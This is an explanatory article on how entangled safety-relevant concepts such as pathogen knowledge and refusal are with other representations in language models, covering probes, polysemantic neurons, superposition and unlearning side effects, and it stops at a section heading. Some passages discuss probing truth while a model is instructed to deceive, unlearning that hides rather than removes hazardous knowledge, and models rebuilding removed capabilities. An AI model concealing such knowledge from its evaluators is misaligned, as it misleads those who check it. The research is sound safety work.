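# Measuring how entangled a safety-relevant concept is with other model representations

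## What it means for a concept to be entangled

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it acquires a great deal of knowledge about the world in the process. It stores this knowledge in billions of numerical weights, and the same weights can serve many subjects. A concept here means anything that a model can represent or act on and that people can name, such as refusal, gender or virology. Two concepts are entangled when they share enough weights that changing one concept also changes the other.

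Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen but can still teach immunology. Immunology students have to learn how antibodies recognise a virus and why some viruses escape them, and part of that knowledge would also help someone make a virus more dangerous. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) states that the design of vaccines and therapeutic antibodies also shares its mechanics with attempts to make a virus more transmissible. The developer could change the model's weights to remove chosen knowledge (unlearning) or alter its internal state while it runs (steering). Either may damage its ability to teach immunology, and the developer would like to know by how much before trying.

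### Activations, directions and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called an activation. The length of this list depends on the model. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,536 numbers for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 5,120 for one with 14 billion. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and its output is one number.

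Many of the concepts a model represents have no single neuron that stands for them, so a developer may not be able to switch off the pathogen neurons and leave the rest alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) extracted about a million features, meaning single variables that the model represents, from an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It then compared a random sample of these features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

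Much of the work on concepts looks at directions. An activation of 5,120 numbers is a point in a space with 5,120 axes, and a direction is a line in that space along which a concept grows stronger or weaker. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the activation for the Matterhorn may lie far along the directions for tallness, symmetry and peak, and perhaps along one for the Matterhorn itself.

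The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that models represent concepts in this way generally. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as a sum:

activation ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Each d is the fixed direction of one concept, and each s is the strength of that concept in the text. This hypothesis has empirical support, since researchers have found directions for many concepts, and adding or deleting one often changes the output as expected. A stronger version adds that independent concepts have perpendicular directions, so a developer can control one concept without affecting the others. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, reject that addition because a space cannot have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions. If a model has more concepts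 than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

A common way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. For truth, a researcher collects activations for true and false statements and fits one weight to each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Those weights are a direction. High accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activation. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, a probe can score well by memorising individual words, and even a sound probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

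To find out what the model relies on, a researcher has to intervene on its activations or weights and observe what happens to the output. The two simplest interventions on activations are deleting a direction, which removes the activations' component along it, and adding a multiple of it, which strengthens or weakens the concept.

### Shared neurons, overlapping directions, shared effects

Researchers use "entanglement" to mean different things. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses it for structure that two fields of knowledge share inside the network, whether representations, processing pathways or parameters. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where an intervention on one safety behaviour changes others, and makes no claim about the internal cause. Entanglement inside the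 network can also take different forms, because two concepts can share neurons or have overlapping directions. A model can have one of these kinds of entanglement without another, so it matters which kind a measurement captures.

Two concepts can share neurons without having overlapping directions, even in a layer with only two neurons. Suppose that concept A raises both neurons by 1, while concept B raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both concepts use both neurons, so switching off either neuron damages both, but their directions are perpendicular. Half the sum of the two outputs gives the strength of A, half the difference gives the strength of B, and deleting A's direction leaves B intact. The concepts are therefore completely entangled when measured by shared neurons, but not entangled at all when measured by the angle between their directions.

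Two directions can overlap without having the same effects on behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, then separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting features that aligned with the probe but had little effect on the answer flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, features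 high on both rankings flipped 12% and those that only aligned with the probe flipped 8.5%. Geometric closeness is therefore only weak evidence of what the model uses.

Two directions that are perpendicular at one layer can still affect each other in the model as a whole. Wollschläger and colleagues found two perpendicular directions that both influence whether a model refuses a request. Within a single layer, deleting one cannot change the reading along the other. But deleting either one made the other appear less strongly in the activations at later layers. The layers in between do more than add directions together, so they can turn a change along one direction into a change along another.

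### Packing and shared knowledge

Directions may overlap for two different reasons, which *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls incidental and structural interference. The paper's example of incidental interference is marine biology and abstract algebra, which almost never appear in the same text. A model with too few dimensions can use the same ones for both topics and rely on context to tell them apart. This is a case of superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Structural interference occurs when concepts overlap because they are related. For example, the days of the week may share a small region of the space, where their arrangement reflects their order, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

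*Scaling Monosemanticity* found that the features closest to one for immunology included features for immune suppression, particular diseases such as colds and flu, immune responses and vaccines. Representing related concepts in similar directions can help a network. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia passages, and words that often co-occurred ended up with overlapping directions. The overlap helped the networks reconstruct the lists because, for example, a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas".

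The same experiment shows that the two causes mix. Clusters of related words were distinct when the network had 200 dimensions for 10,000 words and weaker when it had 800. Adding weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, brought them back. Related concepts may thus lie close together partly because that arrangement is economical, so a small angle between two directions is not enough to tell how much of their overlap comes from packing.

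The distinction matters to the developer because better tools could in principle undo packing. Nothing in marine biology depends on abstract algebra, and the context already distinguishes the two. A more precise tool could act on the shared dimensions only when the text is about marine biology, or a different training procedure could give each subject its own directions. Neither change would require removing facts about either subject.

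When harmless and harmful uses depend on the same knowledge, a tool that locates the knowledge more precisely can't separate them. For example, an immunology lesson and a harmful plan may both require the same fact about how an antibody binds to a virus. The developer can only delete the fact for both uses or keep it for both.

A model can also use the knowledge it retains to recover what the developer removed. In an example from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a model no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, but can infer it because it still knows that both are children of Arthur and Molly. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which the target fact must not be deducible from the facts that the model retains. Meeting this standard means removing some of the supporting facts too, although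 they also answer harmless questions. Wang and colleagues search for the least damaging set of facts to remove that breaks every route they can find to the target, which reduces the loss of harmless knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with dangerous capabilities, which a model may rebuild by combining pieces of knowledge that are harmless on their own.

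Not all knowledge in a dual-use field is inseparable. Ronchetti attributes the overlap there to shared vocabulary, shared representations in the early and middle layers, and superposition, the packing of many features into the same dimensions. He measured where the activations for harmless questions lie and confined the weight changes to the remaining dimensions. Harmful compliance fell from 22.5% to 3.9% in one model but only from 30.6% to 23.3% in another, with no loss on the matched harmless questions in either. The weaker result could reflect knowledge that really is shared or a limit of the method, and we can't tell which from these figures alone.

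### What deleting one direction takes from another

The geometry of overlap is simple enough to work through by hand. Let u and v be the directions of two concepts, each with length 1. Their cosine, c, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. To delete u from an activation x, a researcher computes how far x extends along u and subtracts that part:

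x′ = x − (u·x)u

Applying this to v itself gives v′ = v − cu, which has squared length 1 − c². Deleting u therefore removes a fraction c² of v's squared length. The loss is 9% when the cosine c is 0.3 and 64% when it is 0.8.

Steering follows a different rule. Adding one unit of u to an activation moves the reading along v by c, without the square.

| Cosine between u and v | Squared length that v loses when u goes | Length of v that remains | Movement along v when steering adds one unit of u |
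|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.60 | 0.8 |

A modest overlap between two concept directions can be nearly harmless when deleting one of them but still noticeable when steering with it. At a cosine similarity of 0.3, removing the first direction leaves the second with 95% of its length, but steering along the first also moves the representation 30% as far along the second.

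These percentages describe directions at one layer and don't measure how much the model knows. Even at a cosine of 0.8, what is left of v still rises and falls with the second concept, so later layers may be able to use it. The first concept may also remain. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting the direction a probe found does not remove the information the probe used, and recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before drawing any conclusion.

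One practical question for the developer is whether a model can lose its pathogen knowledge and keep its immunology. Wybitul and colleagues have direct evidence that the answer depends on the model's internal structure. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text, varied how separate biology was from everything else in each model, and then made each one unlearn biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the most separate biology lost about four times less of their other knowledge than the most entangled model under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times less under a third. Entanglement is the likely cause, but the training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models that affected the results.

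The other question is whether a developer can steer a concept, for example to make a model more honest or more cautious, without changing its other behaviour. When Siu and colleagues steered models away from false statements, the models' political views also shifted.

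## How many concepts share a neuron

A polysemantic neuron responds to, or contributes, several unrelated concepts. One neuron in a small language model, for example, was active in academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If such a neuron also helped to represent pathogens, switching it off would affect the other subjects too. A developer would therefore like to know how many concepts a typical neuron carries. Scores from 2023 suggested that most neurons were hard to interpret. In late 2026, researchers at two companies argued that most neurons are much simpler than those scores implied, but others disputed how much their evidence proves.

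On the input side, a neuron computes one number from the activation that reaches its layer, and it fires when this number is far from zero. On the output side, the layer multiplies the number by the neuron's fixed list of weights and adds the result to the activation passed to later layers. The same neuron can look mixed from one side and simple from the other, so its score depends on which side a researcher examines.

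### Scores based on what makes a neuron fire

The simplest way to score a neuron is to have a person read passages on which it fires strongly and judge whether they have anything in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had a person rate the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale that went up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. According to Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), a 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron did.

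Reading passages by hand is slow, but language models can do it instead. One model reads the passages and writes a short description of the neuron. Another model receives only the description and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token of new text. The description gets a higher score when the predictions are closer to the real values. A project of this kind, started by Nick Cammarata at OpenAI in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

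A low score doesn't prove that a neuron carries unrelated concepts, because the rater may have missed what the passages share. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition model Inception v1, fires for both cats and cars. Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape that appears in both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). A high score can also mislead, because the passages that make a neuron fire most strongly don't show what it responds to at moderate strength, and a description that lists two unrelated concepts can still predict the neuron's response to both well.

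Sparse probing starts with a concept, such as French text, rather than a neuron. A researcher trains a probe to detect the concept using only a few of a layer's neurons. If a probe with one neuron separates French from other text almost as well as a probe with all of them, that neuron is a good detector of French. If accuracy climbs only as the probe gains more neurons, the concept is spread across several neurons. Researchers have found clear examples of both patterns. The result depends heavily on the comparison text. A neuron that perfectly separates French from English might also fire on computer code, and the researcher would miss this if the test set contained no code.

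### When two meanings share a word

Some neurons look polysemantic only because words are ambiguous. Suppose a neuron fires for both financial banks and river banks. A metric that counts overlapping neurons would record two unrelated concepts in one neuron. But the neuron may only detect the word "bank", before the model has distinguished the two meanings.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the overlap comes from the word itself in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*. They selected 407 nouns and verbs, each with at least two clearly different meanings, from a collection of sentences in which people had labeled word meanings, and then compared sentences in pairs. The sentences and overlap values below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

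| Word | Meaning | Example pair | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "The bank approved the loan" / "The bank raised its fees" | 0.50 |
| Same | Different | "The bank approved the loan" / "They fished from the bank" | 0.40 |
| Different | Same | "The bank approved the loan" / "The lender raised its fees" | 0.25 |
| Different | Different | "The bank approved the loan" / "They tuned the violin" | 0.20 |

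For each pair, the researchers compared the outputs of a layer's neurons at the target word. They summarised the result as a *lexical contribution ratio*:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) ÷ (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

The invented values give R = (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.5. A ratio above 0 means sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning, and a ratio of 1 means the word accounts for all of the overlap.

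The ratio was above 0 in all nine models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion weights. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it fell with depth from 0.74 to 0.29, as one would expect if later layers resolve a word's meaning. The largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, averaged 0.45. Ait Hou and Hwa also examined neurons that a standard score identifies as polysemantic. When the inputs contained ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated these neurons shared a word.

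The 57% figure applies only to ambiguous words and isn't the share of polysemantic neurons that are false alarms. Ait Hou and Hwa also built a corrected score, which subtracts the overlap expected from word form when a neuron is a strong detector of particular words. The correction removed the flag from about 10% of the flagged neurons, on average across GPT-2's layers. They consider this a lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 strongest detectors of each word. Even so, most of the flagged neurons still need another explanation.

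A developer who wants to remove pathogen knowledge could have the same problem with "virus", which also means a kind of malicious software. A neuron that detects the word would respond to it in both biology and computer security texts. To test how much this sharing matters, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the outputs of chosen GPT-2 neurons with their averages and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. Replacing neurons that respond to one meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. Replacing neurons that respond equally to both meanings changed perplexity by less than 0.2 on either set. Since the model loses little when these shared neurons are replaced, counting them as entanglement exaggerates the likely damage.

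Leaving the word detectors unedited also makes edits slightly more precise. The researchers used ROME, a method for rewriting individual facts in a model's weights, to change what GPT-2 predicts for one meaning of a word. They then scored how well each edit preserved the other meaning. The score was 0.519 for ordinary edits and 0.540 when they edited only neurons that distinguish the meanings, a statistically significant difference.

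### What a neuron adds

The scores so far concern what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses a tool called the J-lens to examine what each neuron adds to the model's activation. *J-space, open models* (Elie) explains the measurement behind this tool. The researcher nudges the activation at one layer, records how the final layer changes in response, and averages over many texts. The average gives the typical effect of any change at that layer, which the researcher can translate into the words that the change makes more likely.

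One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, looks polysemantic from its inputs but has one clear function in its output. It fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". Its automated description, which covers only when it fires, does not mention the name.

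Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is good evidence that single neurons are readable, but weaker evidence that a developer can switch them off safely, because the 1% figure covers only concepts added at the same time. When a neuron's value is negative, it adds the reverse of what it usually adds. It could therefore add one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, and switching it off would remove both even though it never adds them together.

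### Are neurons already clean?

Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. He audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and scored each neuron's positive and negative sides, called poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, though many of these also have closely related minor uses. Around 7% have two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. Because a neuron's two poles may do different jobs, the share of whole neurons with a single job could be lower than 90%.

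The estimate also depends on whether the researcher counts weak firings. One neuron fires most strongly for the Titanic, but it also fires more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A researcher who counts all its firings may therefore find several related concepts instead of one. Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary and cautions against relying heavily on any single score.

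Weak firings could still matter to the developer, because switching off a neuron removes them along with the strong ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much weak firings contribute in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which neurons are grouped into experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

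Most of a neuron's weak firings therefore have little effect on the average prediction. They could still matter for some concepts, because a model might lose much of what it knows about a rare subject, such as a particular virus, with almost no change in its loss on general text.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and which later neurons used its output, and grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

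They also repeated the 2023 approach of testing written descriptions, with AI agents that could run experiments on each neuron. A model that read only a neuron's description could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, predicting its strong firings token by token made up for 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are far better than those of 2023, although random text is an easy comparison. Distinguishing a passage about one virus from one about a related virus would be a harder test and closer to what a developer needs.

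For side effects, the essay's explanation of why concepts share a neuron matters more than its 90% figure. Cammarata thinks a neuron starts with one function and branches into neighbouring ones as training continues. He rejects the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

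If this account is right, it is mixed news for the developer. A neuron that helps to represent pathogens would rarely also help to represent Korean text or web requests. It would more often help to represent neighbouring parts of biology, which the developer wants to keep.

### Replies to the Goodfire results

The 2.9% result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family.

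| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers do not contradict Cammarata's estimate, despite the title of the group's post. A model could use 286,000 neurons for a token, and each neuron could still have only one function. The study does show that larger models use more neurons for each prediction, so anyone trying to explain or change that prediction has more to examine. The group plans a separate study to test the 90% figure.

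The group also found that the Goodfire test somewhat understates the share of active neurons the model keeps. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the share rose from 7.8% to about 18%. When the group ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same loss limit.

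In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons may look specialised because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the model Goodfire tested. The choice of expert in that model depends much less on what the token is, so this explanation may not apply there.

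testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, questions the text on which Goodfire based its conclusions. Interpretability research is meant to help people anticipate behaviour that they have not seen before, and neurons that are easy to describe on familiar text may behave differently on unusual text. The post suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on system prompts, and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. That last category is especially relevant to concepts such as refusal. A neuron with one job in ordinary conversation might have another when a user is trying to get around a refusal, and a description drawn from ordinary conversation would miss it.

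Other critics doubt that the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His objection would hold even if every neuron had a clear label, because labels do not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

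### Concepts per neuron and neurons per concept

Polysemanticity scores count the concepts in a neuron. To remove a concept, a developer also needs to know how many neurons it uses, and this number can be large even when every neuron is clean. Suppose that a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 10 concepts, and that each neuron carries exactly one of them. The average concept then occupies 100 neurons. More generally, counting every pairing of a neuron with a concept gives:

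neurons × average concepts per neuron = concepts × average neurons per concept

If each neuron represents only one concept, the average number of neurons per concept is the number of neurons divided by the number of concepts, so a concept can still use many neurons. Anthropic found that few features in Claude 3 Sonnet closely match a single neuron. This is compatible with each neuron representing one concept, because a feature may depend on many neurons that each do one narrower thing.

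Some behaviours involve a manageable number of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice of verb, kept the neurons with the highest scores, and set all the others to their average output. Keeping about 200 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed it almost entirely.

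Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, did not give a smaller set than neurons did, so neurons can be a practical unit for locating a behaviour. But this test covered only subject-verb agreement, a narrow grammatical choice, in simple sentence templates. A field of knowledge such as virology contains thousands of facts and may not fit in a comparably small set.

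Even individual facts can be hard to remove. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons to find which ones a model needs to recall a fact, and usually had to switch off many before the model got the fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers could still follow how the model recalled it. Recall also ran through several paths, which helps explain why removing a few neurons is often not enough.

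The "John" neuron shows how changing a neuron with a single function can still cause side effects. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget John the Ripper because it is a hacking tool. The neuron's only function is to add the name "John", which contributes to the model's answers about both the tool and the Gospel. Switching it off would weaken both answers, and other neurons might still let the model recall the tool. To remove the fact reliably, the developer would have to change more neurons, each of which may also serve facts unrelated to hacking.

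The same would be true of pathogens, since an immunology lesson and a harmful plan can use the same single-concept neuron. A low polysemanticity score means that the neuron's role is easy to name, but it doesn't measure how many harmless answers depend on that role. Because harmful and harmless uses are hard to separate, unlearning methods may also end up hiding hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that most of the methods they tested appear to do this.

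Concepts that share no neurons could still have overlapping directions elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably pack extra features into the running activation that passes from layer to layer, but not into the neurons. Her reasons are that the running activation needs compression much more, and that packing features everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, deleting one concept's direction could damage another concept even when the two use entirely different neurons.

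## Superposition: more features than dimensions

The packing that Linsefors expects in language models is easiest to study in small networks, where researchers choose the features and can measure the packing exactly. In a language model, they first have to estimate what the features are, which makes the measurements much less reliable.

### A small network with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. The experiment works as follows:

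1. Each input is a list of numbers, one for the strength of each feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Features that are usually zero are called sparse.
2. The network squeezes the list into a layer with fewer numbers than there are features. Each feature has its own direction in this layer, and the layer holds the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.
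3. To reconstruct a feature, the network reads the layer along that feature's direction, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. This last step is the ReLU function.
4. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, and errors on important features count for more.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was absent. When all the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU step, a network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

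*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest case to explain why sharing a dimension can reduce errors. Two features, each either 0 or 1, point in opposite directions along one dimension, so the layer holds the first minus the second. A positive number means the first is present, and a negative number means the second is. The network makes a mistake only when both are present, because they cancel out and it reads both as absent. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, both occur together in 0.01%. Giving the whole dimension to one feature would cause an error every time the other occurred, in 1% of inputs. Sharing has the lower total error as long as each feature is present less than half the time.

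In the same example, the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU step recovers rare features almost perfectly. A developer who uses a linear probe to check whether pathogen knowledge is gone could therefore get a low score even though later layers can still read that knowledge.

These experiments show that networks can use superposition, but not that language models do. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition in neurons.

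### Interference and dimensions per feature

Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the features' directions, and f₁, f₂ and so on their strengths. Reading the layer h along the first direction gives:

w₁·h = (w₁·w₁)f₁ + (w₁·w₂)f₂ + (w₁·w₃)f₃ + …

The first term is the feature being read. The others are *interference*, the contributions of other active features whose directions overlap with w₁. When all directions have length 1, each dot product is a cosine. The ReLU removes interference that pushes the reading of an absent feature below zero. Adding a negative constant can also cancel small positive interference, but it lowers the readings of features that are present.

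Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² ÷ [(ŵᵢ·w₁)² + (ŵᵢ·w₂)² + …]

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature's overlap with itself. If all directions have length 1, D is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has a squared cosine of 1 with itself and 1 with its partner, so D = 1/2. In a pentagon, each feature has a cosine of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the two features further away. The squares add up to 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so D = 2/5. The five scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

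When the researchers trained a network with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features, the scores clustered at fractions such as 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, each corresponding to a regular shape. They suspect that this neat geometry is partly specific to their toy model.

Which features share a dimension depends on which ones occur together. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together became perpendicular if there were enough dimensions. Otherwise they pointed in similar directions, like the co-occurring words in Prieto and colleagues' networks, and when dimensions were scarcest they merged into one direction.

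Opposite pairs are the worst case for side effects, because deleting one direction deletes the other completely. If a pathogen feature had such a partner, the partner would probably belong to a subject that rarely appears alongside pathogens, so tests on biology text alone would miss the damage.

### How small overlaps add up

A language model has thousands of dimensions, and in such a large space packing forces very little overlap between any two features. For n directions in m dimensions, the *Welch bound* gives the lowest possible value of the largest cosine, ignoring its sign:

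largest cosine ≥ √[(n − m) ÷ (m(n − 1))]

With 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least about 0.03. With a million directions, this minimum rises only to 0.032. At a cosine of 0.03, deleting one direction removes 0.09% of the other's squared length. But the worst pair in a trained model may overlap far more than the minimum.

Small overlaps still matter because a feature's reading includes interference from all the other active features. Suppose every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.03 or −0.03 and every active feature has a strength of 1. The table shows the total interference on one feature's reading, where a value of 1 is as large as the feature's own reading at full strength.

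| Other active features | Typical interference when signs are random | Interference when all signs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 30 |

With random signs, most of the interference cancels, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of active features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that, on average, fewer than 300 estimated features were active per token in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, so the 300 row is only a rough guide, but it suggests that interference may not be negligible. Interference may also explain some side effects of steering.

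The number of active features also determines how many dimensions a layer needs. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear readout to work on every combination of features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. If the readout instead searches for the few active features, the width only has to grow roughly in proportion to that number. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference in a model's weights as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model instead of one answer at a time.

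### Which features get a dimension to themselves

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan et al., 2022) calls each feature's fraction of a dimension its *capacity* and defines it with a formula equivalent to the one for D. No feature can have a capacity above 1, and the capacities of all features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

Training error is lowest when each feature receives capacity until the benefit of adding a little more falls to a common threshold. For some important features, the benefit is still above the threshold when they have a full dimension, so they don't share it. For some unimportant features, even the first small amount of capacity brings too little benefit, so the network ignores them. Only the features in between share dimensions.

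The researchers derived an exact rule for a toy model that adds up the squares of its features. The rule depends on the features' kurtosis, κ, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. For κ above 3, the value for a normal distribution, a feature of importance v receives:

capacity = [(κ − 1) ÷ (κ − 3)] × (v ÷ λ) − 2 ÷ (κ − 3)

Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. The threshold λ is set so that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. If κ is 11 and λ is 1, the formula becomes 1.25v − 0.25. Features with an importance of 1 or more then get a whole dimension, those at 0.2 or below get none, and a feature at 0.6 gets half. When κ is 3 or less, no features share dimensions.

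Virology is probably a small part of a model's training text, so knowing it reduces the average error only a little. On this account, much of the model's knowledge of virology would share dimensions with other subjects. But the rule assumes that features occur independently, and virology and immunology features clearly don't.

Capacity also doesn't show what a feature shares its dimension with. A feature with a capacity of 1/2 could share it with one feature that points in exactly the opposite direction, and deleting the first would then remove that feature too. It could also share it with about 1,100 features that each have a cosine of 0.03 with it, in which case deleting it would barely affect any single one of them.

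### Estimating features with a sparse autoencoder

All these formulas require the features' directions, which nobody knows in advance for a language model. Researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation in two steps:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The first step uses many learned directions e to compute a strength f for each feature in an activation x. The second step rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions d, weighted by these strengths. The directions d together form the *dictionary*. The constants b and c are also learned. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total strength, which keeps most strengths at zero.

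The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so that size isn't a count of the model's features. Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Each of the three dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

### Counting effective features

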